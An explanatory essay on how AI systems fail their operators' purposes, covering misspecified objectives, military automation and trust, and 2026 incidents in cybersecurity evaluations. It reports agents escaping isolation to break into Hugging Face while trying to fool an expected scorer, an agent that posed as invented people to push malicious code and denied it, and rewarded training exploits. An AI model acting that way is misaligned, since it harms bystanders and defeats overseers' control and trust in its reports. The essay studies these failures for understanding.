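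The share of the models' error that came from variance, called error-incoherence, grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less likely to repeat, so error-incoherence was still higher.

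Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. An operator who switches to a larger model for hard tasks may therefore see fewer mistakes but find them harder to predict.

When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change, as the formula predicts. The officer can average truck requests in the same way, but not truck movements, because people usually cannot reset the world between attempts, as Hägele and colleagues note.

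They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited. Bias can have other causes than a wrong goal. For example, a model that has learned a wrong date will keep repeating it. Variance also doesn't rule out a wrong goal, because an agent could pursue the same bad end by different means, with different results each time. The models date from 2025, and nearly all the measurements used tasks with a known right answer.

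The researchers also believe that the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted. Where they don't match, part of the bias comes from the objective, and Hägele and colleagues worry that this part will become the main source of error as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. If developers rewarded the truck planner for never running short rather than for sending the right number, a more capable planner might order 14 trucks even more consistently.

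## How a purpose is lost between the operator and the machine

A planner rewarded for never running short of trucks goes wrong because of its reward, which the developers chose before it planned any convoys. Other machines receive their purposes in more stages, through orders, engineers and training data, and people can lose part of a purpose at each one.

### From the wish to the shot

According to MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguish three versions of a system's purpose: the wish (what its creators imagine it doing), the design (the objective they build it to optimise) and the behaviour (what it actually does). An armed force adds the commander's order between the wish and the design. If the machine learns, what it has learned comes between the design and the behaviour.

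The commander at the airfield orders the lieutenant to protect it from air attack. She doesn't mention her returning pilots, because any officer would know not to shoot them down, or the village under the flight path, because she hasn't thought about falling wreckage. She also doesn't say how many friendly aircraft she would risk to stop one bomber, because she has never decided. The lieutenant could also take her order too literally and ground every flight so that he can safely fire at anything in the sky, but she wants the airfield protected so that aircraft can use it.

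The lieutenant's order may never reach the battery. Engineers wrote the firing rule years ago for any airfield that might buy the battery, and she can only choose among the modes they provided. A radar measures speed and direction but not hostility, so the engineers had to use speed and path as a substitute for hostility. This works well on most nights, but it also made the airfield's own damaged jet a target.

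Suppose the manufacturer replaces the rule with a program trained on thousands of recorded radar tracks, each labelled "hostile" or "friendly", and rewarded for correct answers. This objective is closer to the commander's purpose than the old rule was. But the recordings all come from one range, where friendly aircraft always arrived from the west and the aircraft playing the enemy never did. The program can get a perfect score by learning that aircraft from the west are friendly. Testers who use other recordings from the same range will find nothing wrong.

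Then a storm makes the airfield's jets come home from the east, and the program labels them hostile.

Even a program that had learned to tell friend from enemy could fail the commander in a situation nobody had described. Suppose an enemy pilot decides to surrender and flies slowly towards the runway with his wheels down. The program correctly labels his aircraft hostile, and the battery shoots it down. The commander would much rather have captured the pilot and his aircraft. She may never learn that he was trying to surrender, because the log shows one enemy aircraft destroyed and the lieutenant reports a success.

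### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the view, held by many people in the 1950s, that a machine must always remain open to correction because people had made it. His main objection was that a machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, which means people's criticisms may be valid but come too late. He compared people in this position to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

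An operator may have a working off switch but lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener mentioned a similar problem in patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they can't sense their bodies' position. If an aircraft covers the last 10 kilometres to the airfield at 250 metres per second, the lieutenant has 40 seconds to act. He can press the button in one second, but he may need several minutes to find out who is flying.

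Even a slow machine can defeat its operator's purpose if it acts faster than the operator learns of the results. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory owner programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible. He goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". He was especially worried about machines that learn, which he thought armies might use to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, such a machine might win on points at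 the cost of national survival.

In *God and Golem, Inc*, finished in 1963, Wiener compared automation to the magic in folk tales, which grants what people ask for, not what they should have asked for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and get it as compensation when a factory accident kills their son. Wiener thought badly stated purposes had done little harm in the past only because people lacked the technical means to carry them out. He accepted that engineers could design a device to fail harmlessly, but only if they had already recognised the danger.

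### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the part of his reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have, he argues, are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel's checkers program is a good test of this. Samuel had reported the year before, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote its program. It needed the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a game. The programmer didn't know how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it should count for or against a move, so he can't have intended the particular weights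 the program arrived at. But he did intend the program to win, and the weights helped it win, so Samuel could fairly call them subsidiary intentions.

The program trained on radar tracks is a harder case for Samuel. Like his checkers program, it found its rule by a procedure that its developers specified, but they would have rejected "aircraft from the west are friendly" if they had seen it. Samuel is right about where the rule came from, but a rule can follow from people's instructions and still defeat their intention. This was less of a problem in checkers, because all he wanted from a game was to win by the rules.

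Samuel may also be right that machines have no will, which would make Wiener's warning more serious. A lieutenant who thinks his commander has made a mistake may question the order, but if a battery can do only what follows from its instructions, it cannot make up for a mistake in them.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". Computers had done a lot of good by then, but Wiener had warned about machines that act before people can interfere, and there had been few of those to judge by. As Samuel noted, people used computers mainly to store and process information, and nobody had fully achieved the automatic factory. The AI agents that exceeded their orders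 in 2026 are a better test of Wiener's fears.

### The wrong weights

A specification can mention everything the commander cares about and still give it the wrong weights. Suppose the battery estimates the probability p that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Let M be the cost of missing an attacker and F the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Holding fire has an expected cost of pM, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The battery minimises expected cost, so it fires when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

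p > F / (F + M)

The engineers set M at 9 and F at 1, perhaps because their contract penalised every missed target, while the friendly aircraft in their tests were only simulations. The battery therefore fires whenever p is above 1/10. The commander has good shelters and many of her own aircraft in the air, so she would set M at 1 and F at 4, and fire only when p is above 4/5. An aircraft now approaches with a 0.3 probability of being hostile.

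| | Battery's weights | Commander's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed attacker | 9 | 1 |
| Cost of a friendly aircraft shot down | 1 | 4 |
| Fires when p is above | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of firing at p = 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Expected cost of holding fire at p = 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The battery fires. If 100 such aircraft approach and its estimates are calibrated, about 30 are hostile and 70 friendly, and it will fire at them all. If it never misses, the commander loses 70 friendly aircraft, which is a loss of 280 by her weights, compared with 30 if it had held fire.

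The battery has done what its specification requires, so it is reliable. Anyone who knows the threshold could have predicted every shot, but every shot was against the commander's purpose.

Testers could easily miss the problem, because the battery and the commander disagree only when p is between 0.1 and 0.8. If only 2% of the test cases fell in that range, the commander would agree with 98% of the battery's decisions and might attribute the rest to ordinary error. A better radar would hide the problem further by moving more of the estimates close to 0 or 1. With perfect identification, the two sets of weights always lead to the same decision. But if the enemy then jams the radar, the estimates will become uncertain again and the battery will shoot down friendly aircraft.

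Once someone notices the error, an engineer can fix this battery by changing one number, but the new number may not stay right. If the enemy begins bombing the airfield every night and destroys the shelters, the commander may want a missed attacker to count for 9 after all.

### Objectives that leave something out

If the specification leaves out something the commander values, it contains no number for that value that could be corrected. Economists have long studied a similar difficulty between people, the principal-agent problem. An employer (the principal) loses when an employee (the agent) pursues goals that differ from hers. As *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains, she also bears the cost of structuring and monitoring his work. No contract can cover every case, so she depends partly on his common sense.

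*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how bad the outcome can be when a machine has only its objective to go by and that objective omits something a person cares about. In the paper's model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and always wants more of each. The machine's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person sets the objective once, and the machine then maximizes it.

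The paper's example is a program that chooses what the users of a website see. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four amounts. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Suppose that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that neither can fall below zero, and that the program raises revenue and engagement equally.

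| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Program's score | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, because they had too little revenue and engagement, but they later lose more than they gained. The program's score rises the whole time, so designers who watch only the score cannot tell when to stop.

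Under the general theorem, for any level of value to the person, u, however low, a machine that fully maximises the incomplete objective will leave her with u or less if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The machine can beat the highest score available among states worth at least u to her by reducing the omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. The highest scores overall therefore lie outside those states. This holds whatever method the machine uses to find them.

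The guarantee requires that, for every value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition, for example when each extra unit of revenue is worth less to the designers than the last. When the condition fails, a machine can sometimes maximise an incomplete objective while the person's situation keeps returning to an acceptable level.

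The floors also matter, because an omission does the most harm when the machine can greatly reduce what was omitted. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 3, the website would end with a total value of 18.8, more than it started with.

These assumptions fit some machines much better than others. A battery with a fixed firing rule can only fire or hold fire, so it has few ways to trade one thing for another. A program that also controlled the airfield's flight schedule would have more. Suppose its objective is to minimise hits on the runway. It might ground a few flights at dusk, when aircraft are hard to identify, and the commander might approve. If nobody stopped it, it could go on to ground every flight, since it could then fire at anything in the air without identifying it first. This would make the runway as safe as the program could make it, but would also leave it unused.

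People usually step in, or the machine runs out of time before it reaches the extreme. The theorem describes what happens if neither occurs, so it is a reason to supervise such machines, not a forecast that every incomplete objective ends in disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on limiting how strongly a system optimises. In the website example, such a limit would help if the designers knew to stop at 20.

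Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two kinds of restraint can help. If the machine leaves everything its objective omits unchanged, then any gain in its score is a real gain for the person, provided the objective scores the attributes it includes the way she values them. They admit that this is hard to require when the omitted things are numerous and unknown. The person can instead revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always covers what she currently cares about most. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources, doesn't prevent her from changing its objective, and doesn't change the world faster than she can react. The lieutenant has 40 seconds, so he can't count on the third condition.

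### Trusting a machine for its values

If nobody can describe every situation in advance, the lieutenant might do better to learn what the machine prioritizes. Roff and Danks argue in *Trust but Verify* (2018) that soldiers need this kind of knowledge before they can properly trust an autonomous weapon.

Soldiers trust a rifle because it is reliable and predictable, and they don't need to ask why it does what it does. Their trust in one another relies on knowing why their comrades act as they do. Training can't cover everything that happens in a battle, but this knowledge helps soldiers anticipate one another in situations that none of them has met before. In their talk slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks call the first kind of trust "thin" and the second "thick".

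The weapons Roff and Danks have in mind can select and attack targets, respond to changes in their surroundings and plan beyond the immediate goal. A weapon that adapts may do something new even in a familiar place, so soldiers cannot predict its behavior as they can a rifle's. Roff and Danks conclude that thin trust is not enough. Soldiers would need to understand the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions, but current methods of buying weapons and training soldiers don't allow this. Paradoxically, more autonomy therefore means less trust, at least in the near future.

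In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of a person who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or what it will treat as hostile. To judge whether the robot will do the right thing, the person needs to know how it "values the world" and which actions are open to it.

The battery with the wrong weights shows why knowing a machine's values is attractive. A lieutenant who knows that the battery treats missing an attacker as nine times worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft can predict its decisions in untested cases. He can also see that he shouldn't trust it with his own pilots.

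However, the battery's values are two numbers that an engineer typed in. A learned program may have nothing so easy to read, and Roff and Danks warn that human ideas of reasons, beliefs and desires may not apply to such machines. They suggest three ways for soldiers to build trust anyway. A specialist could handle the weapon, as handlers work with military dogs. The weapon could train with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or armed forces could change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands them.

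Handlers and joint training would help soldiers notice a machine's habits, but those habits can mislead. A handler who spent a year with the radar program on the manufacturer's range would conclude that it distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft. He would have no reason to suspect that it was only detecting whether an aircraft came from the west. To find out, someone would have to fly a friendly aircraft in from the east or examine what the program had learned.

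The argument is also weaker for narrow machines. Pfaff considers reliability an adequate standard for a program that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle check its answers and retrain it. He sees a different challenge in generative AI that analyses intelligence and helps plan operations. People also may not need to treat a machine as a comrade to trust it, because trust as RUSI defines it does not require the machine to have intentions or morality. The lieutenant could meet that standard by learning how the battery decides, without having to settle whether it has values in any deeper sense.

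### Control instead of trust

McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, observes that developers talk about making AI trustworthy, while the states discussing rules for autonomous weapons talk about keeping control. Those states want people to be able to ensure specific behaviour, or at least keep it within tight limits, and they almost never discuss relying on a system to behave as desired. On this view, the lieutenant doesn't need to know what the battery values if he can make sure it never does what his commander would forbid.

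An operator can control a machine without steering it by hand. Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can use such systems to extend their own will while remaining in control and responsible. For example, a commander who chooses the place, the hours and the kind of target before she switches on a weapons battery has already decided much of what it will do.

But Danks's own advice shows where the operator's control ends. He wants a person to make a "go/no-go decision" before a weapon starts its mission, because it may be impossible to recall the weapon afterwards. This is a form of control, but the operator can't make the decision well without knowing how the weapon is likely to act once the mission starts. From then on, she has to trust it.

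McFarland notes that research on organisations offers two views of trust and control. They may be substitutes, so that a manager who trusts her staff less needs more formal control, or they may support each other. He makes room for both by suggesting that the law should set limits on what a system may do without dictating how it stays within them, and that designers should make sure operators never have to trust the system beyond those limits.

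At the airfield, the commander could forbid the battery to fire unless the probability of "hostile" is above 0.8. She would no longer need to trust the engineers' weights, because the battery could not act on them where they differ from hers. But her limit is also a specification, and she can leave things out of it as easily as the engineers did. If the battery calculates a probability of 0.95 when the enemy pilot comes in to surrender, it will still shoot him down.

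## AI agents that went beyond their orders

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each found that AI agents they had tested for hacking ability had targeted real people or organisations. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The phrase recalls Wiener's folk tales and Samuel's insistence that a machine is not a genie. Unlike the airfield's battery, these agents searched for ways to complete their tasks and found some that nobody had authorised.

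### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model caused most of what followed. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded.

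According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were told to use only the named weakness and warned that any other method would fail. They were also supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. But about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

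Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of them may only be very hard, but others are impossible because the named weakness gives no way to reach the flag.

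Under mission command, a subordinate who finds that her orders no longer suit the situation tells her commander, if she has time. Many of these agents ran for days, so they had time to do this. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to what the other agents were doing. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone.

### What the agents were after

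The first explanation was ordinary cheating. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. In August, OpenAI still described them as having "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the check worked.

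METR's figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 gave access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 89 gave task solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. METR judged the main motive to be the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The two accounts therefore differ in emphasis, and most agents had both motives.

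The evidence is weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the sorting, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The three visiting researchers used it because they had far too much material to read in six days. METR did not check the classification of motives in detail. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

If METR is right about the motive, hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents were acting to pass the check and the flag was only a means of doing so.

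The goal of passing the check doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts because the results would help the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for this reason. OpenAI trains its models to work together when it gives them a tool for doing so, and it believes the habit spread to situations where they had no such tool.

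The agents also recognised that they were exceeding their authorisation. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few showed restraint, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because that counted as manipulating a real person. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

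OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is fair, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill without harming bystanders, and the agents pursued a pass mark. The agents were also unreliable, because they broke the specification's rule about the named weakness. They were unpredictable too, although OpenAI had some warning. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May, but incident-response staff had not understood what this meant.

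### The institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. In late July it asked agents to solve challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data, on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
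|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes from AISI's longer technical report, says the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its challenge. The agent invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used one of its invented people to support the denial. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

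AISI had given its agents far more freedom than OpenAI had. It allowed them onto the internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

It is hard to say whether the agents were unreliable, because the written task did not rule out deceiving a stranger, much as the airfield's firing rule does not mention damaged jets. Alignment of purposes is easier to judge, since AISI plainly did not want its agents to attack the public.

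Whether AISI could have predicted the behaviour is disputed. AISI did not anticipate how far the agents would go. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets, but he wrote this after the event and after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. AISI concedes part of his point, saying that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

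### Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's withheld model

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest case to April, three months before Anthropic found it.

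In this case, the agents were told to break into fictional targets in an isolated exercise, but someone had misconfigured the test, and the agents wrongly assumed that the systems they reached were part of the simulation. They were following orders, like a soldier in an exercise who fires at the opposing team without knowing that someone has loaded his rifle with live rounds by mistake.

An AI agent in a test should still stop when it sees that it is doing real harm. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that three models behaved differently from one another once evidence emerged that their targets were real. An agent that continued after that was no longer doing what Anthropic wanted, whatever the test had led it to assume. Before then, the failure lay mostly with the test and with Anthropic's ability to foresee what its set-up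 would allow.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This counts as a reliability failure if the limits were part of the model's specification. Comparing this model with Mythos 5 would require knowing how often each strayed, on what tasks, and with which safeguards on.

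### The machine, the permission or the test

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions commentators who wondered whether the developers were staging stunts to show how powerful their products were. That doesn't fit the facts well, because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, and AISI has no model to sell.

Three explanations deserve more attention. The agent may have been capable but pursuing the wrong objective. The people in charge may have specified its permissions badly. Or they may have misconfigured the test in a way that caused the agent to do things it would not otherwise have done. More than one explanation can be true of the same incident, and investigators can separate them by asking what would have happened if only one factor had been different.

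AISI found agents going out of bounds even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. This weakens the case for blaming the tests, which rests on tasks that were impossible or seemed so. Agents at OpenAI strayed mostly when their task was impossible, and AISI admits that in a number of runs its own faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Impossible tasks also occur outside tests. A commander may order supplies by Thursday without knowing that the depot has burned down. She would expect her agent to tell her about the depot, not break into another army's stores.

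Bad permissions explain AISI's incident better than OpenAI's. AISI had not forbidden the conduct, so an explicit rule might have prevented it. But after a member of the public challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests that it could tell people would object even without a rule. It might also have been playing an attacker in what it thought was a game. AISI says its evidence on what the agent understood is mixed.

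METR describes the enormous efforts OpenAI's agents made to get around a rule. The rule stated that other methods would fail the task, but not that OpenAI wanted to measure one particular skill or that third parties were off limits. The agents treated the rule as an obstacle to passing.

Better instructions might therefore have helped at OpenAI too. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product, Codex. The prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is the best evidence for the permission reading, but OpenAI changed the software along with the prompt, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop.

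The evidence for a wrong objective comes mainly from training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes accidentally rewarded the research model's conduct. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, found a way to access the original and was rewarded for copying it. Another had to set a particular time on a social media post. The interface did not allow this, so the agent gained administrator rights on the computer and changed the time, and it was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs. A machine that learned from such rewards would learn to pursue the result by whatever method worked, as the agents did in July.

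The consistency of the agents' behaviour is also evidence that the attack was not a random malfunction. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. But they were reading one another's messages, so this is much weaker evidence than 533 separate decisions would be. The 1,200 agents that made contact were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

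In the Hugging Face case, the most likely underlying cause seems to be a wrong objective learned in training, which the impossible tasks brought out. The objective need not have included doing damage, because an objective that leaves out the interests of bystanders is enough. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's inquiry told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

AISI's incident is harder to classify because the instructions didn't address the agents' behavior and some of the prompts were faulty. An experimenter could learn more by running the same challenge on a sealed copy of the internet in four versions, with the task either solvable or impossible and the behavior either explicitly banned or not. If agents strayed only when there was no ban, the lack of a ban would be to blame. If they strayed only on impossible tasks, the task design would be to blame.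 If they strayed in all four versions, it would be hard to blame anything but the model.

Such an experiment would still not show what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR did not examine either question in its own inquiry at OpenAI, so the only account of the training comes from OpenAI.

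### From the tests to ordinary use

Agents went out of bounds in about one of every 12 runs at AISI. Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. The difference is weak evidence about the models, since Mythos 5 appears in both sets. AISI gave every agent open access to the internet, while Anthropic's tests were supposed to be sealed off, so most of Anthropic's agents probably could not have attacked anyone real. A more useful rate would be based only on runs in which an agent could have reached a real target.

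AISI's 10 runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, that the public cannot buy the models in that configuration, and that it has no clear indication of similar conduct outside testing. It claims only that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, which 10 runs are enough to establish regardless of the true rate.

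OpenAI likewise calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier. It offers customers an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI reports that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs the company examined.

Suppose an agent exceeds its orders in 8% of hard hacking tasks with its safeguards off, and that safeguards cut this rate by a factor of 100, to 0.08%, or one task in 1,250. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,750 runs without an incident, by the rule for failure-free tests. A company that gave its agents 100,000 such tasks a year would still have about 80 incidents a year. Most companies give their agents much less risky work and should expect far fewer incidents, but nobody can calculate how many from a test that includes only hacking tasks.

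How a safeguard lowers the rate also matters. A prompt may change what the agent pursues, but a filter only stops some of what it tries, so the old rate may return if the filter fails or someone turns it off. An armed force that wanted agents to break into enemy networks would have to turn off the filters against hacking, because they would block the mission. Its agents would then work under conditions much closer to AISI's than to an ordinary customer's, with hard and sometimes impossible tasks and real targets within reach.

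## How operators come to rely on machines and fail to stop them

When an armed force turns off an agent's filters, the person supervising the agent may be the only safeguard left. People also miss things, and how much they miss depends partly on the machine they are watching. An estimate of how often a task will go wrong therefore has to include how often the operator fails.

### Better machine, worse result

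In an invented example, a program at the airfield labels approaching aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 5% of them wrong. The lieutenant catches 90% of its mistakes, so 0.5% of the aircraft end up with the wrong label. The manufacturer then supplies a program that gets only 1% wrong. The lieutenant now sees so few mistakes that he stops watching closely and catches only 40% of them. The share of aircraft with the wrong label rises to 0.6%.

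As with machine B, the combined failure rate is p(1 − c), but here c is the share of the machine's failures that the operator catches. The new program fails a fifth as often as the old one, but the lieutenant misses six times as large a share of its failures, so more failures get through than before. He would have to catch half of the new program's failures to match the old result. A buyer who compared the two programs without him would see a fivefold improvement.

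The lieutenant can also make things worse by overruling the program when it is right. If he does this in a share f of the cases it gets right, the combined rate becomes

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Suppose he distrusts the new program. He catches 90% of its mistakes but also wrongly overrules 3% of its correct labels.

| Program and operator | Program gets wrong | Operator catches | Operator wrongly overrules | Wrong in the end |
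|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program, watchful | 5% | 90% | 0% | 0.5% |
| New program, less watchful | 1% | 40% | 0% | 0.6% |
| New program, distrustful | 1% | 90% | 3% | 3.1% |

The distrustful lieutenant does three times as badly as the new program would alone. This does not mean that better machines generally produce worse results. The new program would be an improvement if the lieutenant caught 60% of its mistakes. Psychologists have studied for decades how far an operator's attention actually falls in this situation.

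### How people form an estimate of a machine

Reliance means using a machine's output or action without checking it independently. In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse." They used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a job without considering how the people left in it will perform.

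An operator rarely understands a complex machine well enough to work out how much to rely on it, so he goes by how much he trusts it. In a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See wrote that people base this trust on three kinds of information: the machine's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. They wanted trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do, and to have good resolution, meaning that it changes when the machine's capability changes. A lieutenant who trusts the battery equally in clear weather and in jamming may have the right amount of trust on average, but his trust has poor resolution, like the estimates of Adams, the officer who gave every drone flight a 60% chance.

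Operators learn little about rare failures from experience. If 20 aircraft approach the airfield each night, a program with a 5% failure rate makes about one mistake a night, and one with a 1% rate makes about one every five nights. At 0.1%, the lieutenant has about a 55% chance of getting through a 30-night tour without seeing a mistake. He could reasonably conclude that the program doesn't make them, and he would pass that opinion on to his replacement.

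Training can worsen overreliance on machines. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, criticises the US Army for teaching air-defence crews through rote drills. A crew that has learned only the standard procedure will do badly in the same unusual situations as the machine, just when human judgement is needed. Displays can also encourage overreliance. If a screen uses the same red symbol for an aircraft that is 55% likely to be hostile and one that is 99% likely, it gives the operator no reason to check the first more carefully.

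In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the job automation leaves to people is so hard. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automated tasks, but even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators are also out of practice when they have to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice in ordinary work.

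In 2004 Michael Vane, a general at the Army's air-defence school, put the same problem to Hawley's laboratory, asking how to make crews alert at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 35 years of working on such systems, Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

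### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. All the students had to watch a set of gauges and respond to certain readings. Half also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was very good but not perfect.

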